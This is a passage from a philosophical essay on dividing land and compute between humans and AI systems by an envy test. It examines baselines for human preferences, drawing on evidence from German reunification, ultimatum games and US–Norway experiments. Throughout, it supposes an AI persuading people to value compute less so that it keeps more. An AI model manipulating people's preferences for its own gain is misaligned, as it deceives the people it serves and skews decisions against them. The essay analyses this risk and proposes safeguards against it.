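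The judge could then ask the person to hear the opposing case from someone with nothing to gain, and to explain their new view. A panel could consider whether that explanation identifies something the old view missed. These conditions would probably exclude most engineered contentment, and would allow some moral growth that the judge would disregard by always relying on the person's earlier preferences.

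The harder problem is deciding who judges whether a change in preferences is moral growth or manipulation. If people control their own recorded preferences, they remain open to the AI's persuasion. If the AI's developer runs the process, it approves revisions that benefit itself. A human majority would also have a stake, because humans keep more land and compute if they refuse to recognise any claim by an AI.

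The history of interracial marriage shows the harm majority control can do. The Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1967, and the following year only 20% of Americans approved. Gallup didn't find majority approval until 1997. If a revision had needed the majority's consent, couples in some states could have waited another thirty years. An independent court can move faster than public opinion, but it can also be wrong.

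The judge could limit abuse by treating revisions differently depending on who gains from them. In the earlier example, an AI tutor's lessons make a woman want more compute. The AI loses by this change, so the judge could accept her revision at once. Nadia's revision benefits the AI that talked to her, so she would have to wait and hear the other side.

This rule is a reasonable protection against an AI that wants to keep its compute, but it slows down an important kind of moral growth. When people with power recognise that others have claims on them, they often have to give something up, and their change of mind benefits the people who argued for it. If AI systems have such claims, Nadia's waiting period disadvantages them. An independent trustee could reduce that disadvantage by holding the disputed compute until she decides, so that neither side gains from delay.

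## Preferences before AI were shaped by earlier institutions

A judge who uses either baseline removes AI's influence on what people want but keeps every other influence, including markets, governments, schools, advertising and the recommender systems that were already selecting videos for people before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Critics can object that the judge treats the resulting preferences as if nobody had influenced them.

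This objection draws heavily on Kanwal and Tran, who argue that people form preferences by using tools, following media and taking part in institutions, and that no system that structures how people interact is neutral. Some institutions openly try to change what people want. Schools teach tolerance, and health campaigns discourage smoking.

Every preference has a history, so that alone is no reason to reject one. The objection becomes serious when different institutions would have led people to judge the same shares differently.

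### A verdict that depends on how people earn a living

Suppose that in 2021, before any contact with AI, the human valued a unit of compute at 1. The unit was worth 0.15 to them for their own purposes. The other 0.85 came from the labour market, where people could support themselves by owning compute and risked losing their income without it. If the government had guaranteed everyone a secure income, w would have been 0.15 instead of 1.

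The original division fails at w = 1. At w = 0.15, the human compares 60 with 55, so the division passes and the AI hands over no compute instead of 40 units. No AI has influenced anyone in this example, but the result still depends on what a legislature did or didn't decide about incomes years earlier.

A defender of the snapshot can answer that the human has the same underlying aim in both societies, which is to be secure, and that compute is a means to security in only one of them. The judge should therefore keep the aims from 2021 and apply them to the institutions in force on the day of the division. If incomes still depend on compute, w should be 1, because the human will need the compute. If a secure income has since been introduced, the judge can lower w to 0.15, much as they would correct a factual mistake.

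This works if institutions change only what goods are useful for. If they also change what people want for its own sake, a preference may outlast the institution that produced it.

In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles reviewed evidence that institutions do change people in this deeper way, through several mechanisms. One is framing. In one experiment, players of the ultimatum game offered less when the instructions described the game as a trade between a buyer and a seller. Similarly, someone who has only known compute as a product for sale may not think of it as something people could have shares in. Rewards are another mechanism, since paying people for something they used to do out of duty can weaken their sense of duty.

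Other mechanisms work more slowly. A market where strangers meet once rewards different conduct from a village where the same people meet every day, and people tend to copy whatever succeeds. Work also affects character. Bowles drew on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work came to value independence more, including in their children. Economic institutions also affect who raises children and what schools prepare them for.

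Someone who has spent twenty years in a labour market that rewarded owning computers might therefore come to see ownership as part of independence. Their w could stay at 1 even after they received the secure income, and updating the facts would no longer lower it.

### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany provides the best-known evidence that preferences can outlast an institution. East Germans lived for four decades under a communist state that kept incomes close together, then abruptly joined the West German system in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used an annual survey of the same households to compare East and West Germans after reunification. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care. The researchers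 counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as pro-state answers.

In a 2006 draft of the paper, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that coming from the East made a pro-state answer 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely in 1997, depending on the situation. These estimates control for income, age, education and occupation, and the gap barely changed after also controlling for how likely each household was to receive government benefits. The gap was larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

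Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of this came from individuals changing their views, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. At that rate, the gap would disappear roughly 20 to 40 years after reunification.

That estimate now looks too optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017 and found that convergence had slowed sharply. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap would close by 2025 for unemployment, but it would take another 98 years for illness, 144 for old age and 208 for care. Extrapolations that long can't be taken literally, but they indicate that convergence had nearly stopped. The views of people who answered in all three years had not moved significantly closer since 2002.

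Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also studied people born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one East German parent leaned more towards the state in all five situations, though the difference was statistically significant only for families and, more weakly, for old age. Being born in the East made no significant difference. A judge who recorded this group's preferences in 2017 would have captured some of the effects of a state that ended before most of them were born.

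Whether communism caused these differences depends on whether the two populations would otherwise have held similar views. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that they would have. The border followed older provincial boundaries, and the areas on either side already differed before the war. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 25.4% of the vote in the future West Germany and 40.6% in the future East. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed were probably more supportive of state provision than those who left.

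Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that earlier differences can't explain why the gap grows with time spent under communism, or why individuals changed their views after reunification. The first point is less secure because the people who left before 1961 came from the older generations, so their departure could also have widened the gap among the old. The second applies mainly to the years before 2002. Support for redistribution is also associated with backgrounds other than communism. According to *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025), Turkish migrants living in West Germany in 1997 favoured redistribution more than West Germans did in most of the five situations. The German evidence makes it likely that institutions changed what people wanted, but the size of the change is uncertain.

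### Fair offers in markets and villages

Other researchers have compared a much wider range of institutions. For *["Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective]* 

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran ultimatum games and similar experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose most common offer was 15%, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In industrial societies, the average offer is typically about 44%.

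Offers were higher in societies that traded more in markets and in those where people depended more on cooperation to make a living. According to the P2P Foundation's summary of the project, *Ethnographic Evidence on Human Sociality from Fifteen Small-Scale Societies*, these two differences explained a substantial part of the variation between societies, but individuals' economic and demographic characteristics did not.

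The design can't show that markets make people fairer. The study covered only 15 societies, nobody assigned them to have markets, and norms of fairness towards strangers may have come first and made trade possible. It is also unclear how broad a preference the games measure. In an essay on the experiments, Henrich argues that games played for cash bring out market norms, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga player who offers a stranger 15% may be saving the rest for relatives.

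Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison of two rich countries. They hired workers online, paired them, and gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. Representative samples of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians then decided whether to redistribute the money. The researchers told a random third of these spectators that luck had decided who got the $6, and another third that the more productive worker had received it. For the remaining third, luck had decided, but redistributing the money reduced the total.

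When luck determined the workers' earnings and redistribution was free, 53.5% of Americans and 78.4% of Norwegians split the money equally. When productivity determined the earnings, only 15.3% and 35.6% did. The researchers used these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness were in each country. They measured inequality on a scale from 0, for an equal split, to 1, where one worker gets everything.

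| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: both kinds of inequality are unfair | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic: only inequality due to productivity is fair | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian: both kinds of inequality are fair | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Average inequality after redistribution | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The researchers randomised what they told spectators, so the study shows that the source of an inequality affects how much of it people accept. But they couldn't randomise who grew up in Norway, so the study doesn't show whether Norwegian institutions made people more egalitarian or egalitarian people built those institutions. Americans and Norwegians disagreed even about pairs of workers whose situation they knew in full, so their disagreement can't come only from different beliefs about how people get rich.

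These studies measured people's opinions about what others should get, not how much anyone values compute. The envy test uses only a person's ranking of the shares. But the two are connected, because someone who expects the state to support them if they lose their job has less need for property that brings in an income. An East German and a West German with the same skills might therefore have valued compute differently.

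### When injustice shaped the preference

One response is to discount only those preferences that bad institutions produced. *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), by the philosopher David Enoch, develops a view of this kind to explain adaptive preferences and when a person's consent should count. Enoch thinks many adaptive preferences involve some irrationality, but that it isn't clear this matters politically, since people are entitled to make irrational choices. He cares instead about whether the preference is autonomous, which it may not be if injustice played the right kind of role in causing it. A person who gives up mountaineering after an accident and a person who gives up a career because of discrimination may adapt in the same way, but only the second preference loses authority.

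Enoch's view applies to the woman in the earlier example, who grew up hearing that computing was not for people like her and would value compute at only 0.15 without AI. If discrimination explains that low value, then on Enoch's view the judge shouldn't rely on it, even though AI didn't influence it.

The person whose income depends on compute is a harder case. Whether 1 is a suspect value depends on whether it was unjust to leave incomes insecure. A libertarian would say it wasn't, provided people got their property through free exchange, while an egalitarian would probably say it was. So the judge can't apply Enoch's test without a view about which institutions are just.

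Asking the public which institutions are just doesn't solve the problem either. If institutions affect people's sense of fairness, their answers will partly reflect the institutions they grew up with. A panel in Oslo would probably correct the baseline differently from a panel in Ohio, and the judge would need a further reason to prefer one panel.

Suppose the judge adopts a theory of justice that requires secure incomes. The judge might then lower w from 1 to 0.15, the value the human would have had under just institutions. If incomes are still insecure, the human loses 40 units of compute because they wouldn't have needed them in a fairer society, and doesn't get the secure income either. Correcting a preference therefore makes sense only if someone also corrects the institution that shaped it.

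But if land and compute are the only resources, the secure income has to come from them, so a theory of what income everyone is owed already settles much of how they should be divided. It might require the AI to pay the human a share of whatever the compute earns. There may then be little left for an envy test to decide, and the judge, who set out to correct the standard for judging the division, will have ended up choosing the division directly.

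This regress is more of a problem for correcting the baseline completely than for correcting it partially. People can know that it was wrong to keep women out of computing without knowing what a perfectly just economy would look like. A judge could correct for a short list of injustices that nearly every theory condemns and leave the rest of the record unchanged. The judge would still have to estimate what the woman would have wanted without the discrimination, which involves all the difficulties of estimating what people would want without AI.

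### Normal and moral baselines in coercion

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar choice in *Coercion* (1969) when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. He proposed that a threat makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the owner should never beat the slave.

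A counterfactual baseline has the same ambiguity. The judge could ask what people would want without AI if other institutions had been as they really were (the normal reading) or as they should have been (the moral reading). For the woman who faced discrimination, the normal value is 0.15 and the moral value might be 1.

Nozick suggested that when the two courses of events diverge, the relevant one may be whichever the recipient of the threat or offer prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat. Applied to the woman, this test favours the moral baseline, which gives her 40 units of compute in addition to her land. She would rather have the compute whether she values it at 0.15 or at 1.

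The suggestion fails when neither share contains more of everything. Suppose that, for the person whose income depended on compute, a judge would award 60 units of land and 40 of compute under the normal baseline, but 70 units of land and no compute under the moral baseline. At w = 1 the person values the first share at 100 and the second at 70, while at w = 0.15 they value them at 66 and 70. The judge would therefore have to know which value of w to use before finding out which baseline the person prefers.

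A division also affects two parties. In Nozick's slave example, only the slave's preference between the baselines counts, because nobody thinks the owner has a legitimate claim to beat the slave. If the AI has legitimate claims, it will usually prefer the baseline that lets it keep more compute, and Nozick's suggestion gives the judge no reason to side with the human.

### Free from the party that gains

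The best reply to this objection is that a baseline only has to be free from the influence of the party that gains from the division, not from all influence. We already accept this standard for judges. A judge's upbringing, education and choice of newspaper can affect their rulings without disqualifying them, but a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court has to step aside, even if their views about company law are excellent.

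On this view, AI's influence is special because the AI has a stake in the result. A teacher who gave the human a taste for computing in 1995 gets none of the land being divided, whereas an AI that lowers w keeps more compute. The reply also avoids the regress, because a judge can usually find out who gains from a division without deciding which institutions are just.

The drawback is that, in the case of the woman who faced discrimination, the AI still keeps compute because of an injustice it didn't cause. The AI didn't rig the standard, but that doesn't give it a right to the compute. Similarly, under English law, a person who buys stolen goods in good faith generally has to return them to the owner. A defender of the baseline might therefore need to add the short list of widely condemned injustices after all.

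The reply is also harder to apply when the AI's developer shaped the earlier institutions. Google and Meta, which both develop AI, had been running recommender systems and selling advertising for more than a decade when ChatGPT came out. Suppose one such company spent the 2010s persuading customers to rent computing power from it instead of owning machines, and this lowered the human's w from 1 to 0.5. A snapshot from 2021 would record 0.5, and the company's AI would have to hand over 30 units of compute instead of 40. The party that gains would have influenced the standard, even though no chatbot was involved.

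By the reply's own logic, the judge should remove that influence too. The starting point then depends on who the other party is, so the rule becomes

uᵢʲ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢʲ(Xⱼ) for every human i and every other party j,

where uᵢʲ stands for the preferences human i would have if party j, and anyone who owns or controls j, had never influenced them. Against the AI of the company that promoted rented computing, the judge would use w = 1. Against the AI of a start-up founded in 2021, the judge would use 0.5. It may seem odd for one person to have two values for compute in the same division, but each inequality compares only two shares, so the rule is consistent. An even split always satisfies it.

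The rule has weaknesses. The older company could transfer its AI to a new firm with no history, so the judge would have to trace who owns it. If two companies had each done enough on their own to lower w, each could again claim that w would have been low anyway, so the judge would have to remove their influence together. The rule also applies to people. In a division among many people, landowners who had taught their tenants to expect little would lose the benefit of that, which seems right. But neighbours, relatives and friends also influence each other's wants all the time, and removing all of that influence would not leave a recognisable person.

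A sensible limit would be to remove only influence that was large and served the interest of the party exerting it. This would cover the company's campaign for rented computing, but not the influence of a grandmother who preferred books to computers, even if she were also a party to the division. Many cases between these will be disputed, and a developer with twenty years of data about its customers will know more about its own influence than anyone arguing against it.

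### An AI has no earlier preferences

Every version of the test so far has used a baseline to protect the human but judged the AI by its current preferences. Those preferences come from the AI's designers, who may also gain from the division.

Suppose a developer builds an AI that doesn't care about land or compute and wants only to be useful to people. A judge can then give the human all 100 units of land and all 100 units of compute. The human envies nobody, and the AI values both shares at zero, so it doesn't envy the human. The designers engineered the AI's contentment, just as an AI could engineer a person's, by removing any claims it might have had before anybody proposed a division.

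Less extreme design choices also affect the result. If the human has all the land and the AI values both goods equally, the human can't have any compute without making the AI envious. If the designers instead make the AI value a unit of compute three times as much as a unit of land, the human can have all the land and up to 33 units of compute. A developer that shares in what the AI owns therefore has a reason to make it value both goods equally, while a developer that sides with the human has a reason to make it value compute more.

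A snapshot of an AI's preferences at its release gives it only limited protection. It prevents the developer from gaining by retraining the AI to be content with less shortly before the division, but the judge can't record preferences from before the AI existed. An earlier version of the language model, from before its developer gave it a consistent character in the final stages of training, may not solve this, because it mostly continues whatever text it receives. It can write as a person who wants compute or as one who doesn't, and it is doubtful that it has a preference ranking of its own.

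The counterfactual baseline does not work for the AI either. Without its designers' influence, the AI would not exist, and different designers might have made a different AI. The human in the example, by contrast, would still have existed and had some preferences if they had never met an AI.

In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Steve Petersen defends creating artificial persons who want to do our chores. He argues that such a being can have a good life by doing what it wants, and that it isn't a frustrated version of someone who would have preferred a different life. On this view, a judge can accept the AI's contentment as it is.

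*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2025) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) says that designers should give such AIs a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore other values. If an AI remained content to receive nothing after real exploration, its contentment would be better evidence of its interests than that of an AI that couldn't consider anything else.

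Parents shape their children's wants, so an AI's wants can't be dismissed merely because its makers shaped them. The young Germans with East German parents seem to have picked up some of their views about the state from their parents, but that isn't a reason to ignore their votes. Still, parents have limited control, children often rebel, and most parents don't shape their children's tastes to get a larger share of the family's property. A developer may have far more control over an AI's wants and a direct interest in the outcome.

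Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman take a position close to this in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant AI can be copied in large numbers to meet demand. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they discuss the opposite design, an AI that gets far more wellbeing than any human from the same resources. A judge who wanted to maximise total wellbeing might give such "super-beneficiaries" almost everything. The envy test is less vulnerable to this because it depends on how an AI ranks the shares, not on how much pleasure it gets from them.

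Equal treatment would mean applying the reply about conflicts of interest to people as well as AIs. If an AI can't justify the human's small share by citing a preference it produced, then people can't justify an AI's small share by citing a preference they designed. But a judge who sets aside the human's current preference can look for an earlier one, while the AI has no earlier preference to consult.

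The judge could instead require the division to pass for every positive value that each party might have placed on compute relative to land. As before, this entitles the human to at least half of each good. It now entitles the AI to the same, so only an even split passes. This protects the AI from its designers as fully as it protects the human from the AI. But it also gives 50 units of land to an AI that may have no use for them, and the test is worth using only if the AI can have claims.

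A less wasteful arrangement would hold part of the AI's half in trust and let people use it in the meantime. The AI could claim that part if it turned out to want something after a period in which it was free to consider other aims. Its developer could not be the trustee or decide what the AI was free to consider.
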